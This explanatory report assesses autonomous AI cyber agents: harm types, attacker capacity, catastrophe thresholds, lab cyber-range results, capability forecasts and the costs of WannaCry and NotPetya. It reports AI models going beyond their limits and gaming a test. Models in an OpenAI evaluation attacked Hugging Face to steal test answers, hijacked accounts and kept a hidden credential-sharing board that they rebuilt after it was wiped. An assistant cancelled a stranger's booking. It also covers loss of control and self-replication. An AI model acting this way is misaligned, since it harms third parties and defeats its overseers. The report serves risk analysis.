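# The damage an autonomous cyber agent could do: disabled computers, stolen data, seized devices and physical harm

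## What is an autonomous cyber agent, and what kinds of harm are in question?

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computers with little or no human direction. Conventional malicious software follows a fixed program and loses most of its usefulness once defenders learn to recognise it. An agent built on a modern AI model can look at what it has found, change its approach and keep going for hours or possibly weeks. Skilled human attackers are scarce, but an agent's owner can run as many copies as the available computers will support.

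Autonomous cyber agents already partly exist. *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement by the AI developer OpenAI, describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. How much damage an agent with those abilities could do to an economy depends at least as much on the victims as on the agent.

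Two narrower terms are used for such agents. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, is a system that can run a whole campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. The term applies regardless of who owns the system. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, write about fully autonomous agents that a state builds for military use. They focus on these because they expect states to design them for attacks on electricity, fuel and water, where the threat of mass disruption gives a government leverage over its rivals.

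### Who is in control

In the most familiar case, a state or a criminal group uses the agent as a tool. People choose the target and the purpose, watch the results and can call off the operation. Their own interests put some limit on the harm. A ransomware gang needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy agency wants to avoid detection.

A state could instead release an agent as a weapon, give it broad orders, and let it choose the targets and timing. Dubber and Lazar describe an extreme version, the "cyber dead hand", by analogy with the automatic nuclear retaliation that strategists have discussed since the 1980s. It would strike back without human input if an enemy had killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford a nuclear arsenal. The people who release such a weapon intend an attack, but the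 attack it carries out may differ from the one they intended.

The remaining case is loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. This can happen if the agent's goals differ from those its builders intended, if an enemy takes over the channel its operators use to command it, or if several agents interact in ways that nobody planned. A limited failure of this sort has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The worst scenarios require a more serious failure, in which the agent survives a determined attempt to shut it down.

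Dubber and Lazar argue that loss of control is more dangerous in software than in robots. A runaway armed robot soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, so they compare it to an industrial accident. Software needs none of these and can copy itself. They add that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, since an agent with fairly ordinary abilities could do great damage if its makers had designed it to attack infrastructure. Their argument is strong, but they give too little attention to the hardware an agent needs. A capable AI model requires a good deal of computing power, and somebody owns that hardware, pays for the electricity and can switch it off, so a runaway agent would have to keep finding new places to run.

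The distinction also matters for defence, because arrests, sanctions and threats of retaliation work on people. They may deter a government from releasing an agent, but they have no effect on an agent that nobody controls any longer.

### Flaws, malicious software and devices

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to enter, disrupt or control a system. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), AI models in 2025 were already strong at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, a weakness that shrank dramatically in 2026.

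A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch for it exists. Once a patch is published, it protects a machine only after the owner installs it, which can take a long time. The most dangerous exploits are what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits. These need no action by the victim, let the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's privileges, and work on more than 10 million systems.

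Some names for malicious software describe how it spreads, and others describe what it does once it reaches a machine. A worm spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ransomware encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking it. A wiper destroys data so that machines stop working. A program can fit more than one of these descriptions. NotPetya, perhaps the most costly cyberattack so far, was a worm that carried a wiper.

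The machines at risk include Internet of Things (IoT) devices and operational technology (OT) as well as office computers. IoT devices are everyday and industrial devices with an internet connection, such as cameras, routers, car chargers and home batteries. An attacker who hijacks a large number of them has a botnet, a set of devices under one party's control. Attackers usually use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or other service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. OT means the computers that run physical equipment in power stations, factories and waterworks, so an error in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve.

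### From a breached machine to a loss for society

Breaking into a computer harms society only if several things follow. The attacker must use that access to affect the machine, for example by erasing its disk. The loss of the machine must then interrupt a service that people use, and the interruption must last long enough, or come at a bad enough moment, to cause financial loss, illness, injury or death.

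If a wiper erases a hospital's booking computers but technicians restore them from backups overnight, patients may notice nothing. If the backups fail, staff can work from paper lists for a while, and if those fail, other hospitals can take the urgent cases. Each fallback that works stops or reduces the harm, even if the earlier ones failed completely. Dubber and Lazar therefore want governments to pay for "analogue redundancy", meaning ways to run essential services without computers, as well as research on stopping the agents themselves.

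Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has an even chance of getting past each of the four links in the chain, and that the links are independent. Then one attempt in sixteen causes a real loss to society. Autonomous agents could make far more attempts than human attackers can, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would cause 625 losses. They may also make several links fail together. An attacker who destroys the backups along with the original data defeats two defences with one action, and if every hospital in a region loses its computers on the same day, none of them can take in its neighbours' patients.

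Damage can also spread beyond the machines under attack. In a cascade, the failure of one system causes others that depend on it to fail, as when a power cut stops the pumps that supply a town with water.

### Six kinds of harm

Attacks meant to do damage fall into four classes, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

Mass data destruction is the easiest of these harms to cause. Wipers erase computers across many organisations at about the same time, with little regard for what each organisation does. In the past this has taken a worm with an elite exploit, which is rare. An agent that adapts to each network it meets might be able to do it with weaker exploits. The attacker would still have poor control over who was hit. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, also hit Russian companies.

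Dismantling a whole sector, such as finance or healthcare, takes much more preparation. The attacker has to understand which systems the rest of the sector depends on and disable them at the same time. Altering data may do more harm here than erasing it, because a bank that cannot trust its ledger may have to stop making payments even if its computers still work.

Disrupting physical operations is harder still. This means temporarily stopping a power station, a factory or a railway without lasting damage to the equipment. The stoppage can still last weeks, because industrial controllers often need a specialist to reprogram them one at a time, whereas an office can restore many computers from backups at once.

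Destructive effects, meaning lasting damage to equipment or injury to people, are the hardest kind of harm to cause. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that hackers cannot override because they work without software. Ships and aircraft have less of this protection, since one that loses its engines while moving does not stop safely.

These harms are ordered by how difficult they are to cause, which only loosely matches how much damage they do. Most countries would lose less from a wrecked factory than from a month without a working payment system.

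Two other kinds of harm fall outside these classes. One is data theft, the most common aim of states in cyberspace. Espionage accounts for about 60% of the publicly attributed state-sponsored incidents in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a catalogue of cyber conflict between countries. The victim's computers can keep working after a theft, and the loss comes later, from what the thief does with the data.

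The other is the seizure of devices. The owner of a hijacked camera may never find out, because the harm falls on somebody else. Halstead and Righetti cite Storm Worm, which left infected computers more or less intact and assembled them into a botnet, whose controllers attacked anti-spam websites and security companies. Seized chargers and batteries are a further worry because they draw or supply electricity.

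### What an attacker can put into an operation

Some attackers can carry out attacks that are far beyond the reach of others. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers by operational capacity (OC), using a scale from the research institute RAND. Each level describes the people, time and money behind a single operation, and an attacker who can mount an operation at one level can also mount those at lower levels.

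| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attacker | Estimated number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal group, well-resourced terrorist organisation | 100–1,000 |
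| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, one year | $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The numbers in the last column are guesses from a survey of roughly twenty experts and forecasters, but they show far fewer attackers at OC3 than lone professionals, which explains much of the concern about agents. A HACCA, by definition, operates at OC3 or above. If lone professionals could each obtain a system that did the work of ten experienced colleagues, the number of attackers at that level might rise from hundreds to tens of thousands.

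That is an upper bound, and probably a generous one, because the higher levels include more than skilled labour. Criminal groups have built up attack infrastructure over time, and states can intercept communications and give their hackers legal cover. Also, not everyone who gained the capacity would want to use it.

### What counts as catastrophic

Writers on this subject use the word "catastrophic" for losses of very different sizes. Dubber and Lazar use the jurist Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that causes enormous losses. Posner places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami towards the lower end of the scale. Lawmakers and AI companies have had to define catastrophe in numbers.

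California set a fairly low threshold. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an agent under a gang's close direction would not qualify on that ground. A model that evades the control of its developer or user qualifies separately. The law exempts lawful activity of the federal government and covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Property includes intangible property, but it is unclear whether that includes the sales a shop loses while its tills are down.

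OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti put the economic threshold at more than $100 billion, a little lower than that wording implies. The difference matters especially for worms, because the two estimate that worst-case versions of past worm attacks would cause damage on the order of $100 billion. They put the damage from NotPetya at roughly $10 billion, which is ten times California's dollar threshold but far below OpenAI's.

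OpenAI also uses the lower standard in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or losses in one incident. Whether an attack would be catastrophic "by OpenAI's definition" therefore depends on which OpenAI document is meant.

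Both kinds of threshold measure damage, and the *Preparedness Framework* has a separate scale for what a model can do. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it was judging the model's abilities, not predicting that hundreds of billions of dollars were about to be lost. These definitions may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

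## How much of an attack can AI agents carry out without people today?

AI agents can now carry out a complete break-in without human help. They have done so repeatedly in laboratory tests and, in July 2026, against a real company. Criminals and state hackers also use agents on a large scale, but in the attacks investigators have described in detail, people still picked the victims and supervised the work. Nobody has publicly documented an agent that kept up a campaign for months against defenders who were trying to remove it.

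In these accounts, an "autonomous" agent may do all the technical work of a break-in while a person decides whom to attack and when to stop, or it may make those decisions too. Published percentages for how much of an attack an agent carried out usually cover only the technical work.

### Attacks directed by people

The first detailed account came in November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through what it found. The group chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported false successes, such as passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check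 its results. The group stole data, but Anthropic did not say how much or name the victims.

The percentage doesn't show how much the attack depended on people. Choosing which ministry to attack may take a person ten minutes, a tiny share of the total effort, but there is no attack without that choice. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the campaign as one with humans "in the loop" for this reason, even though Claude saved the group labour by carrying out most of the operations alone.

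A year later many more attackers had access to that kind of labour through what the authorities call agentic offensive frameworks, programs that developers originally wrote for legitimate security testing. The operator gives the program a goal, and an AI model plans the steps, reads the results and decides what to do next, often against many targets at once. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

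The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing that typical attackers didn't already have. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The phrase "a marked rise" does not specify how many attacks there were or how serious the downtime was. It is also slightly at odds with *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which reported on 3 November that officials had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the flood of newly discovered flaws. Attacks may have increased very quickly over the next three weeks, or the agency may have needed time to work out which incidents involved AI. The second explanation fits better with a rise that began in September.

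The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. It reported campaigns around the world since at least October against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The campaigns used tools that automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data (Constantin, 2026, *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure*). Humans still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

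The FBI did not name victims, say how many incidents there were, identify culprits or announce arrests, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. That week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. But its alert doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many of the attacks succeeded.

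Much of the FBI's concern is about one tool, ARTEX, which appeared as free software in July 2026. Attackers adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then copies were circulating. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet up to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to security researchers, so attackers ran fewer than 8,427 of the visible ones.

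Private companies have published more useful numbers than governments. Microsoft attributed one campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas that a cloud provider keeps for each customer. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike tied Vapor Panda, a group based in China, to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers managed to plant malicious software at nine of the organisations.

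Nine out of 200 is a success rate below 5%. Anthropic's case was similar, with a few successes among about 30 targets. These agents fail most of the time against real organisations, but an attacker can accept a low success rate when each attempt costs little. Getting into nine organisations in a month, some of them perhaps ministries, is a good result for a spy agency.

### The first attack that no person directed

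The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, concluded in early 2026 that nobody had yet shown an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish, a conclusion that remained true until July.

The Hugging Face incident began when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and attacked it between 11 and 13 July in what Hugging Face described as "a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions." Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system picked a target and carried out an attack from beginning to end without its developer intending it to.

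The models took test solutions from the production database behind Hugging Face's live service. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. They used two of those accounts in the attack on Hugging Face and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider harm to those services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The known harm is therefore some stolen data, a few misused accounts and the work of investigating and cleaning up.

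The models did very little damage for such a capable attacker, mostly because of their goal. OpenAI concluded that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They had no reason to erase anything or demand a ransom. An intruder who can run programs on a company's servers and read its main database can often also delete or alter data, so an agent with a destructive goal might have done much more damage with similar access. The incident is therefore good evidence of how far agents can get into a network, but not of how much harm they would do there.

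OpenAI's agents were unexpectedly persistent. They spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. They built a message board to share what they had learned, including stolen credentials, with later agents. OpenAI's staff didn't know the board existed and wiped it by accident while fixing a server outage. Within two days the agents had built another and were coordinating more aggressively than before. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of agents like this deliberately soon.

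OpenAI's staff did not choose the victim or plan the attack. Until July, attackers had always chosen at least the victim. People did set the goal, supply a great deal of computing power and turn down the safeguards, so one can object that the attack wasn't really autonomous, but a government or gang that released an agent as a weapon would do the same. Humans also defined the objective in dozens of AI breaches described by Axios, while the agents improvised the means.

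Two other cases were milder than this incident. In an earlier episode, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke out of a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to attack anyone else. In the other case, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a place in a full fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. The damage was trivial, but the man had not asked for a hack, and he was presumably using an ordinary product with its normal safeguards.

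When Covino and colleagues wrote their memo, they still did not know how long the models in the Hugging Face incident had operated outside their intended environment, what data those models had kept, or how often models try something similar in other tests. They also asked whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did. The dates in the memo suggest that it had not, because OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended.

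Covino and colleagues think the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in state laws such as California's SB 53, which would leave the public dependent on what the companies choose to disclose. That weakens any claim about how rare such incidents are, because there might be no public record if a model broke into a firm less alert than Hugging Face and its developer noticed late or not at all.

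### Tests on simulated networks

Laboratory tests show more clearly what an agent can do alone, because testers control the conditions and can repeat the attempt. The most informative tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

One of the earlier ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and human experts need about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. According to gentic.news, an early version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten.

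The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). Even so, the result shows that an agent's skills can carry over from office networks to the kind of computers that run physical equipment, though not that the agent could damage the equipment.

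These ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. As AISI acknowledged, they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers had also arranged vulnerabilities in a sequence for the models to find. A sceptic could reasonably say that the models were good at solving puzzles with known solutions.

AISI's next major test removed some of those advantages. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It follows many recommended security practices and has no planted route in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control over the company's research systems. They received that objective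 and no further guidance. These are the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The models did original research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This largely answers the complaint about puzzles, since the designers had not planted a solution.

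AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their safeguards disabled, so a member of the public asking the same models for help would not get these results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the test. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. AISI had to switch off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration mistake also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

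The absence of defenders probably matters most. An agent that probes a network for 15 hours creates a lot of detectable activity, and a competent security team might notice it within the first hour. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. It also warns against concluding that AI can already reliably break into every well-secured organisation, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. But it considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards.

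Some of the tests' limits could make them understate what agents can do. AISI describes its findings as a minimum, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The more capable prototype may have done the hardest parts of that attack. Still, a model's failure on a carefully secured range is weak evidence that real companies are safe from it, because most of them are easier targets.

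Researchers have also studied whether agents can spread by themselves, which affects whether a runaway agent could keep finding hardware. A study in May 2026 examined self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to another machine. A month later, a separate team at the University of Toronto tested an AI-driven worm. The Toronto team kept its worm on an isolated network, as any responsible experiment must, so the test cannot show how quickly defenders on the open internet would notice and block it.

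In an August 2026 study, small models, which need much less computing power, succeeded about one time in ten. An agent that can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Attempts on similar machines are rarely independent, because whatever defeats the first often defeats the rest, so the real chance would be lower.

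### When might an agent sustain a campaign for months?

According to a forecast from early 2026, HACCAs, the agents defined earlier that can sustain campaigns for months, will arrive between 2028 and 2030. The dates are an extrapolation based on the assumption that the length of the tasks AI models can finish alone will keep doubling at a steady rate.

The usual measure is the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability.

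A rough calculation shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose that in April 2026 the best model could do 20 hours of expert work alone, about the length of The Last Ones. The time needed to reach a longer task is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target hours ÷ 20). At 40 hours a week, the dates come out as follows:

| Work the agent must do alone | Expert hours | If doubling takes 8 months | If doubling takes 4.7 months |
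|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for one month | 160 | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| One expert for three months | 520 | Mid-2029 | February 2028 |
| Ten experts for three months | 5,200 | August 2031 | Mid-2029 |

These dates are only a rough illustration. The starting point is generous, since the best model completed The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, short of 80% reliability. The bottom row is closest to the definition of a HACCA, which has to match a criminal group of about ten professionals. But that row treats the group's work as one long task, when much of it could be done in parallel by running more copies of the agent. Most of the dates fall in or near the forecast's range of 2028 to 2030, so the forecast was a sensible guess given the trends of early 2026.

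Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since "substantially exceeded" even the 4.7-month rate, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* noted that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The Zero Energy results point towards a trend, since the success rate rose from zero to 100% across the three models tested, which came out between July and November 2026. AISI's time-horizon estimate limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from letting models work for longer, but a real attacker could do that too.

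The technical part of the forecast now looks too cautious. An agent that can do several weeks of skilled intrusion work on its own seems likely before 2028.

It is much harder to judge whether the rest of the forecast is too cautious. In a campaign that lasts for months, the agent has to stay hidden, get back in after defenders remove it, and keep its own computers running and paid for. Zero Energy tested none of this, and AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The best public evidence is that the agents rebuilt their message board inside OpenAI after staff wiped the first one, but they had no real opponent, because the staff didn't know that anybody was using it. Agents could get better at sustaining a campaign as quickly as their technical skill has improved, but no published test yet measures this against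 people who are fighting back.

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. On a loose reading, which would include a break-in at an electricity company's office even if the power stayed on, such attacks had already happened in the United States, where CISA responded to incidents at infrastructure organisations in 2026. But the British warning may well refer to something more serious.

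More people will also gain access to capable models. AISI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to gain cyber abilities like those in the Zero Energy test during 2027. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse it, but nobody can do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, where they can also remove its safeguards.

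## How much damage could an agent do by shutting down computers?

The worst attacks to disable computers so far were WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread across the world within seven weeks of each other in 2017. They cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and neither used AI. An autonomous agent could plausibly do more damage, perhaps $100 billion in a very bad case. Most of the evidence for a figure that large comes from scaling up these two attacks, so it depends on how accurate the original cost estimates are.

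### WannaCry

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017 and infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. It encrypted their files and demanded payment. It reached about 90% of systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. It also disrupted hospitals in England for about a week, and officials estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

The attack could easily have lasted longer. The worm checked whether a nonsense web address was live, and stopped encrypting files if it was. A security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and the worm did little further damage.

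North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, but the payment addresses took in only about $250,000. The attackers had no way to match a payment to a particular computer, so paying was mostly pointless, and very few victims paid.

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost, so they made their own. They started from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, scaled it up to the whole health service and then to the world, and got about $1 billion. The British government put the health service's cost at £92 million, so estimates can differ widely even for one well-documented victim. For an upper limit, Halstead and Righetti assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, which gives $4 billion. The real cost per machine was probably lower, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer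 and some victims could recover their files. The two researchers have little confidence in either estimate, and usually quote the lower one, $1 billion.

### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Ukraine, the intended target, suffered about 500,000 of the roughly 670,000 infections. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) lists ministries, banks and metro systems among the Ukrainian victims. The worm infected 90% of the computers at one bank and 70% of those at the post office, even though post office staff tried to shut the systems down once they knew about the attack. A group of hospitals lost almost all its Windows systems. An official in the president's administration said that a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and that about half of those were beyond repair.

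NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, probably as a disguise. The encryption was irreversible, as *Ransomware* (2022) explains, so victims who paid could not recover their files. Victims had to restore from backups, if those had survived, or start again with new machines.

The worm reached other countries mainly through companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk came close to losing all its data. One vital backup server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Maersk's chairman said the following January that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while handling much of the cargo by hand. The company lost more than $200 million in revenue. Several sites of Beiersdorf, a German manufacturer, had no email for days, and €35 million of its sales were delayed until the next quarter. An American hospital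 network lost all its Windows systems.

The drug maker Merck had the largest known loss, $870 million according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). Merck's insurance claims later raised the figure to $1.3 billion. Maersk and Merck could pay for a quick recovery. A small hospital or town council that lost every computer on the same day would have had to wait for the same technicians and replacement machines, with much less money to offer.

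### Where the $10 billion comes from

People were quoting a figure of $10 billion for the damage from NotPetya years before anyone showed how to calculate it. *Cyber security of OT networks* attributes the figure to Britain's NCSC. Halstead and Righetti trace it to Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and found no public calculation behind it.

In 2023, Crosignani and colleagues published better evidence, in the only academic estimate that explains its method. They found eight companies outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported a combined $1.8 billion in losses. They then compared those companies' business customers with similar firms elsewhere, and concluded that the customers had lost a further $7.3 billion in profits. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 money, and four-fifths of it fell on the customers.

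The estimate could be too high, because a sale that one company lost may have gone to a rival or happened a month later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments, hospitals and all of Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti get $17 billion when they adjust for these missing victims. They get only $2.6 billion with a different method, which starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. They trust this second estimate less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations" at the time. About $10 billion is a sensible estimate, but the evidence would also fit $3 billion or $17 billion.

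Dollar figures also understate the harm in Ukraine, where income per person was ten to twenty times lower than in the other affected countries. The same dollar loss could therefore hurt people there much more.

### Why most other totals are unreliable

Lists of the costliest cyberattacks often put much older worms at the top. A dataset that the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer compiled in 2024 puts the cost of the email worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) at $65 billion and $67 billion, several times that of NotPetya. Hardly anyone believes these figures, and Johansmeyer doesn't either. Where several estimates had been published, he used the highest, because he wanted to show that cyber losses are smaller than people think even by the highest estimates.

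Published damage estimates for a single worm can differ widely. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source says that Melissa, a 1999 worm, cost more than $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement put the damage at more than $80 million.

Many of the largest early damage estimates came from one consultancy, Mi2g, which used a secret model and had a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Its data imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A long-running survey of American organisations found 1.6-fold growth over the same period. If the survey's growth figure and Mi2g's 1999 figure are both right, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, not $120 billion.

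Halstead and Righetti therefore suspect that the pre-2005 totals are too high by a factor of ten or more. The dataset is still useful for counting attacks. It shows that lone hackers released worms regularly until about 2005, and that the only major worms after 2008 were WannaCry and NotPetya.

### How bad could it have been?

*Cyber security of OT networks* treats NotPetya as the "empirical upper bound" on the damage from one compromised supplier. NotPetya caused the largest loss on record, but larger losses are possible. Russia designed the worm to hurt one country, and it did most of its damage elsewhere by accident. WannaCry ran at full speed for only seven hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw both worms used before either attack, so many computers were already safe.

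Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of worst-case versions in four ways:

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nobody reacts |
| The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Depends on the finance minister's unverified claim |
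| The worm destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of new machines |
| Three scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's (2019) | $85 billion to $193 billion | Does not fully explain its calculations |

The third figure contains a mistake, though correcting it doesn't change the overall conclusion. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion at $500 each.

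The top of the WannaCry range is not credible. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, and people disconnect their computers when they hear the news. Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Once technicians have worked out how to clean one million machines, they can use the same method on the next hundred million.

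The Lloyd's scenarios are more conservative. They involve between 30 million and roughly 73 million infected computers, at a cost of about $2,600 to $2,800 each, far below the $17,000 per computer for NotPetya. But in these scenarios the malware arrives by email and someone has to open it. A worm that could spread without human action might spread further.

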